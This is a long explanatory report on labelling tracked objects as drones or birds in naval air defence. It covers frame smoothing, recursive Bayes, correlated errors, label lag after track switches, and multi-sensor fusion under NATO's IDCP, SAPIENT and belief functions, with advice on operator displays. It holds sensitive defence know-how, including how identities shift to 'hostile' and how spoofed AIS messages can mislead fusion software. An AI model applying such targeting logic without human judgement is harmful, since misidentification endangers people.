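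None of these measures shows whether the label is right. A classifier that labels everything "bird" has a flip rate of zero. Zhang and Wang ran two detectors with eight processing methods on 16 videos and found that accuracy and stability were only weakly correlated. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025) warns that its own consistency scores improve with any procedure that makes the output change less, even one that lowers accuracy.

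An accuracy score alone is just as incomplete. The detector in *DroneGround* (2026), trained to find drones and birds, reaches an average precision of 98.3 percent for drones. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. The same score could result from scattered errors or from missing one drone for several seconds. Muthivhi and colleagues tried to reduce flicker but measured only classification quality, and they recommend that future studies add a label flip rate.

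### Four ways to label the track

The table shows the results of four methods at each of the ten frames, using only the frames received up to that point. The average uses assumed drone scores of 0.8 for frames the classifier labels as a drone and 0.4 for frames it labels as a bird.

| Frame | Latest label | Votes, drone to bird | Average drone score | Probability of drone by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
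| 1 | Drone | 1 to 0 | 0.80 | 70% |
| 2 | Drone | 2 to 0 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 3 | Bird | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 4 | Drone | 3 to 1 | 0.70 | 84% |
| 5 | Bird | 3 to 2 | 0.64 | 70% |
| 6 | Drone | 4 to 2 | 0.67 | 84% |
| 7 | Drone | 5 to 2 | 0.69 | 93% |
| 8 | Drone | 6 to 2 | 0.70 | 97% |
| 9 | Bird | 6 to 3 | 0.67 | 93% |
| 10 | Drone | 7 to 3 | 0.68 | 97% |

The latest label responds fastest but is the least steady. An operator who looked at the display during frame three, five or nine would see the label "bird".

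A running majority vote gives "drone" at every frame and ends at 7 to 3. The vote doesn't weight frames by score strength, so a blurred frame counts as much as a sharp one.

Averaging the scores takes their strength into account. In the example it gives the same label as the vote, but the two methods can differ. If the seven drone frames had each scored 0.55 and the three bird frames 0.05, the average would be 0.40 and the label "bird", despite the 7 to 3 vote for "drone". Averaging would improve the result if the three bird scores came from the only clear views of the object, but it would be a mistake if the classifier was overconfident in those frames.

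*Seq-NMS for Video Object Detection* (Han, Khorrami and colleagues, 2016) made averaging along a track a common way to correct video detectors' scores. Its method, Seq-NMS, links boxes that overlap sufficiently from one frame to the next and finds the chain with the highest total score. It then replaces each score in the chain with the chain's average or maximum. On a standard set of 555 video clips, averaging raised the mean average precision (average precision averaged over the object types) from 44.9 to 51.4 percent, and taking the maximum raised it to 50.5. Averaging reduces the effect of isolated outliers, while taking the maximum lets one clear view raise the scores of all the weak ones. *Feature Flow* (2020) gave the average and the maximum equal weight.

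Seq-NMS processes a whole clip at once, so a clear view at the end can correct a label based on a poor view at the start, whereas a live display can use only the frames received so far. Newer detectors do much of what Seq-NMS does by combining image features from many frames before they assign any label. When *Sequence Level Semantics Aggregation for Video Object Detection* (2019) added Seq-NMS to two versions of such a detector, the scores fell by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Merging labels afterwards is still useful where the classifier handles one image at a time, as in the wildlife study and BirdRecorder.

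### The recursive Bayes calculation

Bayes' rule turns the same ten labels into a probability. After each frame, the software updates the probability from the frame before:

P(drone | all labels) = P(new label | drone) × P(drone | earlier labels) ÷ P(new label | earlier labels)

The vertical bar means "given". *Object Recognition and Identification Using ESM Data* (2016), on recognising objects with a signals receiver, gives the general form for any number of types, each with a prior probability to start from. With two types, odds make the arithmetic easier:

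new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The classifier labels 70 percent of drone frames "drone", but also 30 percent of bird frames. A "drone" label has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, in favour of a drone, and a "bird" label has a ratio of 3/7. Each "bird" label cancels one "drone" label, which leaves four "drone" labels. Starting from even odds, the odds that the object is a drone are (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent.

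This probability rises as similar frames accumulate, while the average score stays near 0.68. It also depends on assumptions that a vote does not require. For example, if birds are 20 times as common as drones in that place, the starting odds of a drone are 1 to 20, and the same ten labels make a drone only about 60 percent likely.

The error rate for birds matters as much as the one for drones. Suppose the classifier still recognises 70 percent of drone frames but also labels half of all bird frames "drone". Each "drone" label then multiplies the odds that the object is a drone by only 1.4, and each "bird" label multiplies them by 0.6. Seven "drone" labels and three "bird" labels give odds of 2.3 to 1, or about 69 percent. A manufacturer's figure for how often a system recognises drones is therefore not enough to calculate how far to trust a "drone" label.

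Muthivhi and colleagues compared a vote with a calculation of this kind. They simulated a camera trap that takes four pictures of an animal, one second apart, then multiplied the classifier's probabilities across the four pictures. The table gives the share of correct labels with their simplest tracker, which links animals by the positions of their centres.

| Video set | Single frames | Majority vote | Combined probabilities |
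|---|---|---|---|
| AnimalTrack | 45.2% | 48.8% | 51.4% |
| MammAlps | 77.2% | 79.4% | 81.9% |
| SA-FARI | 22.3% | 23.2% | 23.5% |

The gains are modest, but linking the frames added only about one millisecond to a process that took 1.2 seconds per sample. On all three sets, combining probabilities did better than voting, presumably because it uses the strength of each score.

Multiplying a classifier's probabilities directly across frames can also multiply its bias. A classifier trained on nine bird pictures for every drone picture may favor "bird" in every frame, and multiplying the probabilities from ten frames counts that bias ten times. Muthivhi and colleagues warn that combining frames can reinforce this kind of imbalance, particularly for rare species. The same risk applies to drones when they are rare among seabirds.

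An object's movement can also be evidence of its type. *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes a tracker that keeps a probability for every type on each track and predicts the object's movement separately for each type. If the object moves as a drone would, the probability that it is a drone can rise even when its shape isn't clear in the camera image.

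### When neighbouring frames repeat an error

The 97 percent figure depends on the assumption that the classifier's errors in different frames are independent, and they usually aren't. A drone that looks like a gull because it is flying straight at the camera will probably still look like one a tenth of a second later.

Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, describe the extreme case of a stationary robot looking at a scene where nothing moves. Successive images differ only by sensor noise, so after a few of them the robot learns almost nothing new. Their robot instead learns how detector results from different positions are related, and plans to look again from positions that should be informative.

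A simple correction is to give each frame less weight. If the ten frames contain only as much information as four independent ones, the software gives each frame four tenths of its usual weight, so the four net votes shrink to 1.6. The odds become (7/3)^1.6, about 3.9 to 1, and the probability is about 80 percent. The chance that the object is a bird is now about one in five, compared with about one in thirty when the errors were treated as independent.

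A mild correlation is enough to cause this. A standard formula for equally correlated measurements says that n frames count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation between any two frames. If r is one sixth, ten frames count as four. With the same r, even an unlimited number of frames counts as only six, and a steady 70 to 30 split would never take the probability above about 88 percent. Real correlations fade as the object turns or comes closer, so a longer track does eventually add information, but this comes from the new views rather than the number of frames.

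Insect videos give direct evidence that a detector can repeat an error across frames. In *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video*, Onal and Chen (2026) tried to correct a detector's label in each frame by using the five frames before it. The detector had failed on 16 of 95 hoverflies, which look much like bees, and the earlier frames could have corrected only one of those 16 failures. For 19 of the 95 hoverflies, every usable earlier detection was labeled "bee". Because the detector failed on only 16, at least three of those 19 must have been labeled correctly in the final frame, so a vote could have replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

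Averaging scores along the track did not help Onal and Chen either, nor did the other methods they tried. The best method barely changed the score, from 0.8866 to 0.8863, and more than doubled the number of reported detections. Because the detector had trained on these test images, the experiment can't show how the methods would work on new video. Many of the earlier "bee" detections also had very low scores, so the detector often had no good evidence of either insect.

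Another remedy is to count only frames that differ enough. Li and Guivant (2020), in *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking*, used lidar and treated two views as independent if the number of laser points on the object had changed by more than a set proportion. A view too similar to an earlier one had no effect on the odds. Mean average precision for pedestrians rose from 57.5 to 73.0 percent, while cars and cyclists, which the classifier already recognised well, gained less than two points each. The pedestrian result probably overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers had stopped the classifier's training early to leave room for improvement.

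If a rule selects only some frames, the result depends on which ones it keeps. If it kept frames 1, 3, 6 and 8 of the example, the vote would be 3 to 1 and the probability 84 percent. Keeping frames 1, 4, 7 and 10, which are all labeled "drone", would bring the probability back to 97 percent.

BirdRecorder's results are harder to interpret for the same reason. Its classifier was right on 98.2 percent of single test images. If errors were independent, two agreeing frames would raise the calculated probability well above 99 percent, which would take half a second at the system's four frames a second. Klar and colleagues report that in difficult flights the probability passed 99 percent within three to four seconds, or 12 to 16 frames. Hard frames probably come in runs, so the extra frames in a run add little. The paper also illustrates the gain with probability curves for individual flights,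 but a calculated probability of 99 percent does not mean that the label is right in 99 flights out of 100. A 2022 field test provides better evidence. In that test, an earlier version of the system correctly classified 98 percent of the red kites that ornithologists had tracked with a laser rangefinder.

### The old label after a jump

A steady label becomes a problem when the track jumps to another object. Suppose the software has followed the drone for 100 frames, labeling it "drone" in 70 and "bird" in 30. A gull then crosses the drone's path, and the track jumps to the gull.

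The drone label leads by 40 votes. Even if the classifier now labels every frame "bird", the vote takes 40 frames to tie. Recursive Bayes takes just as long, because the odds before the jump were (7/3)⁴⁰, about 500 trillion to 1, and each "bird" label divides them by only 7/3. Discounting the frames lowers the stated probability but doesn't shorten the wait, since it shrinks old and new evidence equally.

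At four frames a second, 40 frames take ten seconds, and an object moving at 40 metres a second covers 400 metres in that time. Forty "bird" labels in a row would also be unlikely. A classifier that is right in 70 percent of frames gains an average of four net votes every ten frames, so it would need about 100 frames to return to even odds. The track would carry the wrong label for as long as the software had spent building up the earlier, correct one. The delay is more dangerous in the opposite case, where the track moves from a gull to a drone.

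Several of the methods have this weakness. Han and colleagues found that Seq-NMS could drift between similar objects close together and assign scores to the wrong one. Muthivhi and colleagues list switches between animals among the limits of their method. Some tests exclude the problem. In *EV-Flying* (2025), a set of recordings of insects, birds and drones, the task is to give each track one label, using either the whole track or a short piece of it. The task assumes a perfect tracker, so good results would not show how well a method handles a track that jumps between objects.

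### Forgetting old frames

A forgetting factor reduces the weight of old evidence. Suppose the software keeps 90 percent of its accumulated evidence at each step and then adds one vote for the new frame's label. A label from ten frames ago counts about a third as much as a new one, and a label from 50 frames ago counts for almost nothing. After 100 frames with the same 70 to 30 split, the drone's lead is typically about four votes instead of 40. Four straight "bird" labels are then enough to reverse it.

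Because the software responds quickly to new frames, it mislabels a drone that turns and looks like a bird for four frames, and it gives almost no weight to the clear view it had a hundred frames earlier. With a factor of 0.99, the label would change more slowly and earlier frames would count for more. No single value suits both a drone that briefly looks like a bird and a track that has switched to a real bird.

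Malmström, Kullberg and colleagues (2023), in *Extended target tracking utilizing machine-learning software*, put this choice into one formula:

new estimate = (1 − K) × old estimate + K × newest frame

K is the weight of the newest frame, between zero and one, and 1 − K is the forgetting factor. A constant K of 0.1 gives the 90 percent rule. The researchers instead set K to 1/(t + 1), where t is the number of frames so far, which gives a plain average of all the frames and the starting estimate. The hundredth frame then has a weight of about one hundredth. They correctly argue that an object seen for a long time is unlikely to change its type, but a track can switch from one object to another.

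Their experiment tested only the benefit of memory. They took 20 short sequences of Swedish carnivores, each with two correctly labelled frames followed by one they had deliberately mislabelled. The filter lost two of the 20 tracks on the mislabelled frame. A system without memory lost all 20, as it was bound to, because the researchers counted a track as lost when its most likely type changed. They did not test a sequence in which another animal really did replace the first, where the same memory would have delayed the correct label.

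A more selective method would discard past labels only when a jump is likely. Suppose the drone label is almost certain when the gull crosses, and the tracker estimates a 40 percent chance that it has switched to a new object, equally likely to be a drone or a bird. The probability of "drone" then falls to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50, or 80 percent. Two "bird" labels are now enough to make "bird" more likely than "drone", where it took 40 before. This method keeps the long record for tracks that are not in doubt, but it works only if the tracker detects the crossing.

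### A higher bar for changing a label

Hysteresis means requiring stronger evidence to change a label than to keep it. In the example, the Bayes probabilities of "drone" in the first six frames are 70, 84, 70, 84, 70 and 84 percent. If the screen shows "drone" at 80 percent or above and "unknown" otherwise, the symbol changes five times, even though the software has already combined the frames. If "drone" appears at 80 percent but disappears only below 50, the symbol changes to "drone" at the second frame and stays there.

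*Albireo* uses a similar rule to decide whether an object exists. New objects are tentative, but a confirmed object that recently had a high score is kept for up to two missed frames in a row. This limit prevents the software from following an empty patch of sky for long.

Li and Guivant went further and fixed an object's label permanently once its probability was high enough. This saves computing time because the classifier can skip objects it has already recognised. But their tracker made 31 wrong associations in eight driving sequences, 23 of them in one sequence, and each could have passed a fixed label to the wrong object. The tracker also broke tracks 455 times. Each break started a new track with no label history, so the software had to classify the object again.

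*DroneGround* also proposes judging a drone's payload only once per track, assuming that the payload stays the same throughout the flight. But a drone can drop its payload, and a track can switch to another drone, so a fixed result can become wrong. It should at least include the time when the software computed it.

Hysteresis adds to the delay after a jump. If the screen replaces "drone" with "bird" only when "bird" is 80 percent likely, the track from the earlier example needs 42 straight "bird" labels instead of just over 40. The increase is small because the accumulated "drone" votes cause most of the delay. With forgetting, the threshold accounts for more of the delay because "bird" has a much smaller lead to overcome.

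### What to show beside the steady label

A display can use the track-level label for the icon and still let the operator see the frame-by-frame labels behind it. The simplest way is to add a count, such as "drone in 7 of the last 10 frames". Unlike "97 percent", the count is correct even if the frames were not independent. An operator could still mistake seven agreeing frames for seven independent pieces of evidence, so training would have to cover that.

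The count leaves out the order of the labels, which can matter more. A second object labelled "drone" in seven frames and then "bird" in the next three would also have a 7 to 3 vote and a Bayes probability of 97 percent. But if errors are independent, the chance that three given frames in a row are all wrong is only about 3 percent, so the tracker may well have switched from a drone to a bird. A strip of ten small marks in two colours, shown when the operator selects a track, would let the operator tell the two tracks apart at a glance.

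Operators can't select every track, so the software could also mark any track whose recent labels contradict its icon. Marking a track after three contrary labels in a row would be too sensitive, since a drone would trigger the rule about once every 53 frames. Requiring eight contrary labels in the last ten would mark a drone only about 0.2 percent of the time, but a gull mislabeled as a drone about 38 percent of the time. Repeated errors would cause more false marks, so designers would have to use real tracks to set the rule.

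Some newer detectors combine the image features of many frames before assigning a label, as Onal and Chen recommend for their insects, so they may never produce separate labels for each frame to show or compare. A designer who wants to keep that comparison could run a single-frame classifier alongside the network and store its labels, though this would take more computing.

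## When camera, radar and signals receiver disagree: combining evidence and keeping its source

The camera's ten frames gave odds of 3.9 to 1 that the object near the warship is a drone rather than a bird, after a discount for errors repeated in neighbouring frames. Suppose the ship's other sensors now add evidence (all numbers here are invented). The radar's software favours a bird by 4 to 1, because the echo is weak and the path wanders. The signals receiver reports a drone's control link, which favours a drone by 6 to 1. A bird carries no transmitter, but the receiver sometimes mistakes interference for a control link.

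If the sensors make their errors independently, and drones and birds are equally common in the area, software can multiply the three likelihood ratios:

3.9 × 1/4 × 6 = 5.85

The odds are 5.85 to 1 for a drone, a probability of about 85 percent. A display that shows only "drone, 85%" hides the fact that the radar's evidence counts against a drone.

### What 85 percent leaves out

Leaving out each sensor in turn shows how much the result depends on it.

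| Evidence used | Odds of drone to bird | Probability of drone |
|---|---|---|
| All three sensors | 5.85 to 1 | 85% |
| Without the camera | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Without the radar | 23.4 to 1 | 96% |
| Without the signals receiver | 0.98 to 1 | 49% |

The label depends on the signals receiver, the sensor whose link to this object is least certain. A single receiver usually measures the direction of a signal but not its distance, so the control link may belong to a second drone farther out on the same bearing. In that case the signal is not evidence about this object, and the probability of "drone" is 49 percent. If the signal is equally likely to belong to this object or to a second drone, the probability is halfway between 49 and 85 percent, or about 67 percent.

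A single good camera with no conflicting evidence could also produce 85 percent. The operator could then do little but wait for more frames. With the three sensors above, the useful step is to find out where the signal came from, perhaps by asking another ship for its bearing to the transmitter, since the point where the two bearings cross gives the transmitter's position.

Software that keeps only a single number can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the ship passes its receiver's report to a second ship, whose software uses it to label the object a drone and sends the label back. If the first ship's software treats this label as a new source worth 6 to 1, the odds rise to 35 to 1, or 97 percent, without any new evidence. To prevent this, the software needs a record that the second ship's label came from the first ship's receiver.

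The starting odds cause a similar problem. If birds are 20 times as common as drones, the three sensors' evidence makes a drone 23 percent likely. But if each sensor's software has already allowed for how common birds are, and the ship's computer multiplies the three results, it counts that factor three times and puts the probability of a drone below 0.1 percent. Sensors therefore need to send only the strength of their evidence, so that the ship's computer can apply the starting odds once.

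### NATO's Identification Data Combining Process

NATO's standard for combining such evidence is the Identification Data Combining Process (IDCP), set out in the agreement STANAG 4162. A newer edition has replaced *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), so published descriptions may differ in detail from the current rules. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (Stroscher and Schneider, 2000) describes a prototype built from a draft of the standard for a German air-surveillance centre. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) describes a later version from Airbus and reports that airborne, naval and ground-based systems already use the process.

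It works in six steps:

1. **Association.** The software matches a source's report to a track. For some sources it compares several attempts before it decides.
2. **Conversion.** Each source can make a fixed set of declarations, such as "valid IFF reply". A table gives the probability of each declaration for every kind of object the source can distinguish. The row for the declaration received becomes a list of likelihoods.
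3. **Combining similar sources.** If two sources of the same type report on one track, the software multiplies their lists.
4. **Mapping.** A second table translates what the source can distinguish into the categories the operator needs, such as own, enemy or non-aligned forces, each divided into civil and military.
5. **Fusion.** The software multiplies the lists from all the sources and applies the starting odds, which the standard calls the force mix ratio.
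6. **Decision.** The software recommends the identity with the lowest expected loss.

Mapping is where the process moves from what an object is to whose it is. Suppose the signals receiver declares that the control link belongs to drone model X. It makes this declaration 90 percent of the time when the object is a model X and 5 percent of the time when it isn't, so the declaration favours model X by 18 to 1. Now suppose 40 percent of enemy drones in the area are model X, compared with 10 percent of neutral ones. The probabilities of the declaration are:

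- for an enemy drone: 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.39
- for a neutral drone: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.135

The declaration therefore favours an enemy by only 2.9 to 1. An operator who sees that the receiver has matched the model almost perfectly could easily mistake this for much stronger evidence of hostility.

The categories also have to cover every possibility without overlapping. Bodenmüller's example list for aircraft has entries for drones, missiles and balloons but none for birds, which would have to go under "other air target". If a list has no suitable entry, the calculation still divides the full 100 percent among the wrong ones. The system could therefore classify a false track, like the one Hawley believes led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, as a missile with high confidence.

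### How an identity can change without new evidence

The decision step uses a loss table, which rates how harmful it would be to choose each identity for an object in each category. For each identity, the software multiplies each loss by the probability of that category and adds the results. Suppose the evidence gives a 20 percent chance that a drone belongs to the ship's own side, 30 percent that it is neutral and 50 percent that it belongs to an enemy. The losses below are invented, and a real table would also include the identities friend, assumed friend, neutral and suspect.

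| Choice | Cost if own | Cost if neutral | Cost if enemy | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown", in peacetime | 10 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| "Unknown", in a period of tension | 10 | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| "Hostile", in either period | 100 | 80 | 0 | 44 |

In peacetime the software recommends "unknown". When the alert state changes, the loss assigned to an unrecognised enemy rises and the recommendation changes to "hostile", although no sensor has reported anything new. Bodenmüller names a change from peace to tension and an object's entry into the ship's self-defence zone as reasons for switching loss tables.

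This is a sensible decision rule, but it complicates the track's history. An operator who sees only that the identity went from "unknown" to "hostile" at 10:04 may assume that a sensor detected something then. A useful record would keep the probabilities separate from the recommendation and note which loss table the software used.

### Sending evidence instead of conclusions

Military data links such as Link 16 transmit the final identity. Bodenmüller objects that a ship receiving it cannot tell what the identity is based on, which makes results from different systems hard to compare. The IDCP can instead exchange the likelihoods from steps 2 and 3, before they are translated into friend or enemy. Stroscher and Schneider had already chosen to exchange data at this stage in their prototype, so that the receiving system would lose no information and keep control of its sources. Because each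 possible declaration has a predefined list of likelihoods, a ship can send a short reference to the list instead of all the numbers in it.

The receiving ship could then see that a "drone" label from another ship depends on the same control link as its own. But it would still need a rule for combining evidence that isn't independent. Multiplication is correct only if the sources' errors are unrelated once the type of object is known, and the 2009 edition has a chapter on fusing sources that depend on each other.

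The tables also have to be right. Stroscher and Schneider studied how the results changed when the preset values, including the sources' likelihoods and the starting odds, were imprecise. They found no problem for identification with known, informative sensors, but they give no error rates. They also write that live data behave differently from what specifications suggest, and that only intensive testing can set the parameters properly. Their claim that the final probabilities exactly express the result's reliability therefore holds only if the tables match the sensors' real performance.

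Bodenmüller's treatment of ships shows what goes into one of these tables. Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their name, position and type by radio. The source has two possible declarations, "AIS received" and "AIS not received", so a missing signal also counts as evidence, and someone has to decide beforehand how strong that evidence is. The table puts ships without a transmitter in the same column as ships whose transmitter isn't operating. It has no column for a fault in the receiver, but the IDCP allows different tables for different conditions, such as a jammed radar. A separate table could also cover a failed IFF set, provided the software registers the failure.

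AIS messages are easy to fake. The software uses the reported position to match a message to a track, and the vessel's registration number to look up its country. A ship that broadcasts another ship's details could therefore lead the software to give its track the wrong identity or match its message to the wrong track.

### Finding the source that disagrees

The IDCP checks for conflicts between sources before combining them. In Bodenmüller's version, it compares every pair of sources and reports a possible conflict if one rates a category very likely and the other rates it very unlikely, or if they strongly favour different categories. It also measures the distance between the two lists of probabilities. After fusion, it compares the combined evidence with the starting odds, which can reveal an object that nobody expected in the area. It summarises the results for the operator or raises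 an alert.

The limits set for "very likely" and "very unlikely" determine whether these tests find the disagreement about the drone. With even starting odds, the camera alone makes "drone" 80 percent likely, the receiver alone 86 percent and the radar alone 20 percent. If "very likely" means above 75 percent and "very unlikely" means below 25 percent, the radar conflicts with both other sensors. With limits of 85 and 15 percent, no pair conflicts, and the operator sees a drone label with no warning.

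Krüger and Hirschhäuser (2009), in *Source Conflicts in Bayesian Identification*, argue that two established definitions of conflict each give counterintuitive results. They proposed a measure of coherence instead and compared all of these definitions with experts' own sense of when sources conflict. Krüger (2015), in *Gradual vs. Binary Conflicts in Bayesian Networks Applied to Sensor Failure Detection*, uses a version that compares one source with all the others together. When there are two possible types and each set of probabilities adds up to one, his formula becomes:

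conflict = 1 ÷ (2 × (D₁ × D₂ + B₁ × B₂))

D₁ and B₁ are the probabilities of drone and bird from the source under test, and D₂ and B₂ are those from the other sources combined. For the radar, D₁ is 0.20 and B₁ is 0.80. The camera and receiver together give a D₂ of 0.96 and a B₂ of 0.04. The radar's conflict level is therefore about 2.2, well above the limit of 1.052 that Krüger uses. The conflict level is 1.01 for the receiver and 0.89 for the camera, so the software flags only the radar.

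The flagged source disagrees with the others but may still be right. If the control link came from another drone, the radar's evidence for a bird deserves as much weight as the camera's evidence for a drone. Without the receiver, the camera and the radar have the same conflict level, 1.55, so the measure gives no reason to prefer either. A conflict can also mean that the object's type is missing from the list.

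Krüger applies the same idea across many objects to find failing sensors. Every sensor conflicts with the others occasionally, so the software first records how often this happens in normal operation. It then counts each sensor's conflicts in the last 100 identifications and tests whether the number is too high to be due to chance. In his simulation of air surveillance, where about 5 percent of the sensors were defective, the test with one good setting detected 90.2 percent of the defective sensors and cleared 88.0 percent of the working ones.

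With those figures, the test would still give many false warnings. Among 1,000 sensors, 50 would be defective. The test would find 45 of them but also flag 114 of the 950 working sensors, so only about 28 percent of its warnings would be correct. Krüger suggests that operators might switch off a source after such a warning, which would be rash if nearly three quarters of the warnings were false. A window of 150 identifications did slightly better but would take longer to react to a new fault.

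The test is meant for sensors that give random or deviating answers. Krüger leaves out sensors that always give the same answer, or none, because other methods can easily detect them. Some of the Gettysburg's IFF faults were of this kind, yet the watch apparently got no clear warning.

Krüger and Kratzke (2009) argue in *Monitoring of reliability in Bayesian identification* that operators need to know how far they can rely on an identification before they act on it. They say earlier measures covered only parts of this, and they propose a set of measures for different aspects of reliability. Using several measures fits the drone example, where "85%" is a reasonable measure of the combined evidence but does not show the radar's disagreement or the doubt about the signal's origin.

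### SAPIENT: reports that point back to detections

The UK Ministry of Defence developed SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology), a standard for the messages that sensors and fusion software exchange. Builders choose how to combine those messages. A SAPIENT network has "edge nodes", which can be sensors or devices that act on a target, and a fusion node that combines their reports. The *SAPIENT Proto Files* provide the message definitions that programmers use.

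*SAPIENT Interface Control Document v7*, from the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), changed the message format after trials at a NATO counter-drone exercise. The British Standards Institution (BSI) then took over publication as BSI Flex 335. BSI (2023) announced version 1.0 that July. Version 2.0, *SAPIENT Network of autonomous sensors and effectors* (BSI, 2024), came out the following March, and the standards shop lists it as current.

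In a SAPIENT detection report, a sensor can give an object a class and nest more specific classes inside it, each with its own confidence. A camera might report "air vehicle" at 0.95, "drone" within that at 0.80, and a particular kind of drone at 0.40. This nesting lets software distinguish a real disagreement from a difference in detail. If the radar reports "air vehicle" and the camera reports "drone", the two reports are compatible. "Bird" belongs to another branch, so the radar in the example does contradict the camera.

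A fused report can also refer to the detections behind it by sensor, object number and time. For the object near the ship, the fusion node could send "drone" with references to the camera's, radar's and receiver's reports. An investigator or an operator's display could follow the references and find that the radar had classified the object as "bird". Neither standard has a more direct way to show where a label came from, but this one works only if the sender fills in the references and the system keeps the older reports.

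The references do not show how much each source contributed. The list would include the radar's report even though it counted against the label, and the list alone would not show that the receiver's report had decided the result. To show this, a display would have to fetch the three reports and recalculate the result leaving out one report at a time, as in the table near the start of this section.

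A confidence is also harder to combine than an IDCP likelihood. If a camera reports a drone with a confidence of 0.80, the number might be a neural network's raw score, or it might mean that 80 percent of such reports were correct in tests. That percentage would depend on how many birds and drones the tests included. The fusion node cannot turn 0.80 into a likelihood ratio until someone has measured how often the camera gives that score to drones and how often to birds.

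### Belief functions: separating ignorance from balance

Bayesian fusion gives 50 percent both for an object that no sensor has seen clearly and for one on which two excellent sensors disagree. Dempster-Shafer theory, the main rival method, can distinguish these cases because it lets a source put some of its weight on "drone or bird", meaning that its evidence doesn't favour either. Peri's *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* describes a testbed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that uses both kinds of method to recognise aircraft types from signals receivers and other sensors.

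Suppose the camera puts 0.6 of its weight on "drone" and 0.4 on "drone or bird". The radar puts 0.6 on "bird" and 0.4 on either, and the receiver puts 0.7 on "drone" and 0.3 on either. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights in every combination and keeps what the sources have in common:

- "drone" gets 0.352;
- "bird" gets 0.072;
- "drone or bird" gets 0.048;
- the remaining 0.528 falls on impossible combinations, in which one source supports only "drone" and another only "bird".

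The rule then removes the conflicting 0.528 and scales up the rest to add up to one. "Drone" ends with 0.75, "bird" with 0.15 and "drone or bird" with 0.10. This gives a range for the drone, from a belief of 75 percent to a plausibility of 85 percent. Belief counts only the weight that supports "drone", and plausibility adds the undecided weight. A display could show this range together with the conflict of 53 percent. Showing only the range would again conceal the disagreement, because the scaling has removed it.

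The scaling also causes the method's best-known problem, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh illustrated with a classic example. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to "drone" and 0.01 to "missile", while another assigns 0.99 to "bird" and 0.01 to "missile". "Missile" is the only type to which both sensors assign any weight, so Dempster's rule discards the conflict of 0.9999 and gives "missile" 100 percent, although each sensor rated it very unlikely.

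This example is a weaker argument for Bayesian fusion than it may seem, because multiplying the same numbers as likelihoods also gives 100 percent for "missile". This happens because each sensor gives a zero to the type the other rates highest. If each sensor instead moves 0.001 from its own highest-rated type to the other's, the probability of a missile falls to about 5 percent. Designers can therefore avoid the worst results by never letting an imperfect sensor give any type a zero. Other versions of the belief-function method divide the conflicting weight among the types that caused it, which helps with this example but adds another rule for operators to understand.

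### What a panel could show for each source

A provenance panel would list the sources behind a label when an operator selects the track. For the object near the ship, it might look like this:

| Source | Label | Strength | Age of data | Health | Does it belong to this track? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Drone | 3.9 to 1 | 0.1 seconds | Working | Almost certainly |
| Radar | Bird | 4 to 1 | 3 seconds | Working | Almost certainly |
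| Signals receiver | Drone | 6 to 1 | 8 seconds | Working | Unclear: the bearing also fits another track |

The information in the last column affects what the operator should do, because the strongest evidence for a drone is also the most likely to have come from a different object. It is the oldest of the three pieces of evidence.

Software often combines several of these columns into one number. Bodenmüller explains that the IDCP can use different tables for matches of different quality, so a doubtful association might reduce the receiver's evidence from 6:1 to 2:1. This correction is reasonable, but if the panel shows only "2:1", the operator can't tell whether the sensor is poor or is good but may have detected another object. A second bearing could resolve a doubtful association, but it would not make a poor sensor more reliable.

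The health column should show a sensor as "working" only if recent data have arrived and passed a check, because a power light can stay green while the data are old or missing. If a sensor stops reporting, the panel should keep its row and mark it as silent. Removing the row would make a failed sensor look like one the ship never had.

A panel this size fits on the screen for only one track at a time, and operators have little reason to open it for a symbol they don't doubt. One remedy is a small mark on any track whose label would change if a single source were removed. The object near the ship would get the mark, because without the receiver "bird" becomes slightly more likely than its current label. So would every track that only one sensor has detected, and in some places that might be most of them. Designers could give those tracks a different mark and keep the first one for labels that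 depend on one source while another contradicts it.

### Stored data and the operator's screen

The two standards preserve much of the information such a panel needs, but neither guarantees that anyone sees it. According to BSI, Flex 335 sets out the structure, format and content of messages and gives guidance on how a user interface links to a system's output. A builder could follow the message format, store every reference and still show only one icon with one label. BSI also promotes the standard as a way to reduce operators' workload, but a common message format can't do that by itself.

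The IDCP is more relevant to the display, since Bodenmüller's version summarises conflicts for the operator. Stroscher and Schneider wanted their system to offer a recommendation with whatever explanation the operator might want. They wrote that it had to present its data and results in a way that people would understand and trust. But their design shows the operator inconsistent evidence only "if desired", so whoever configures the system decides whether a disagreement between sensors appears on the screen.

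Commercial command software has the same gap between data and display. Anduril's Lattice has fields for an entry's source, last update and matches with other entries, which could fill the age column and part of the association column. Anduril's documentation describes what the format can hold, but it doesn't show that operators in the field see this information.

US policy largely lets designers decide how much a display shows about the evidence behind a label. The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives feedback on the system's status and that has clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets. The directive does not specifically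 require the display to show which sensors produced a label, how old their data are or whether they disagree. A screen with a status light for each sensor and one combined label could arguably comply, even if the label depended on a signal from another drone.

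## Change logs on air-defence displays: experiments on noticing what changed

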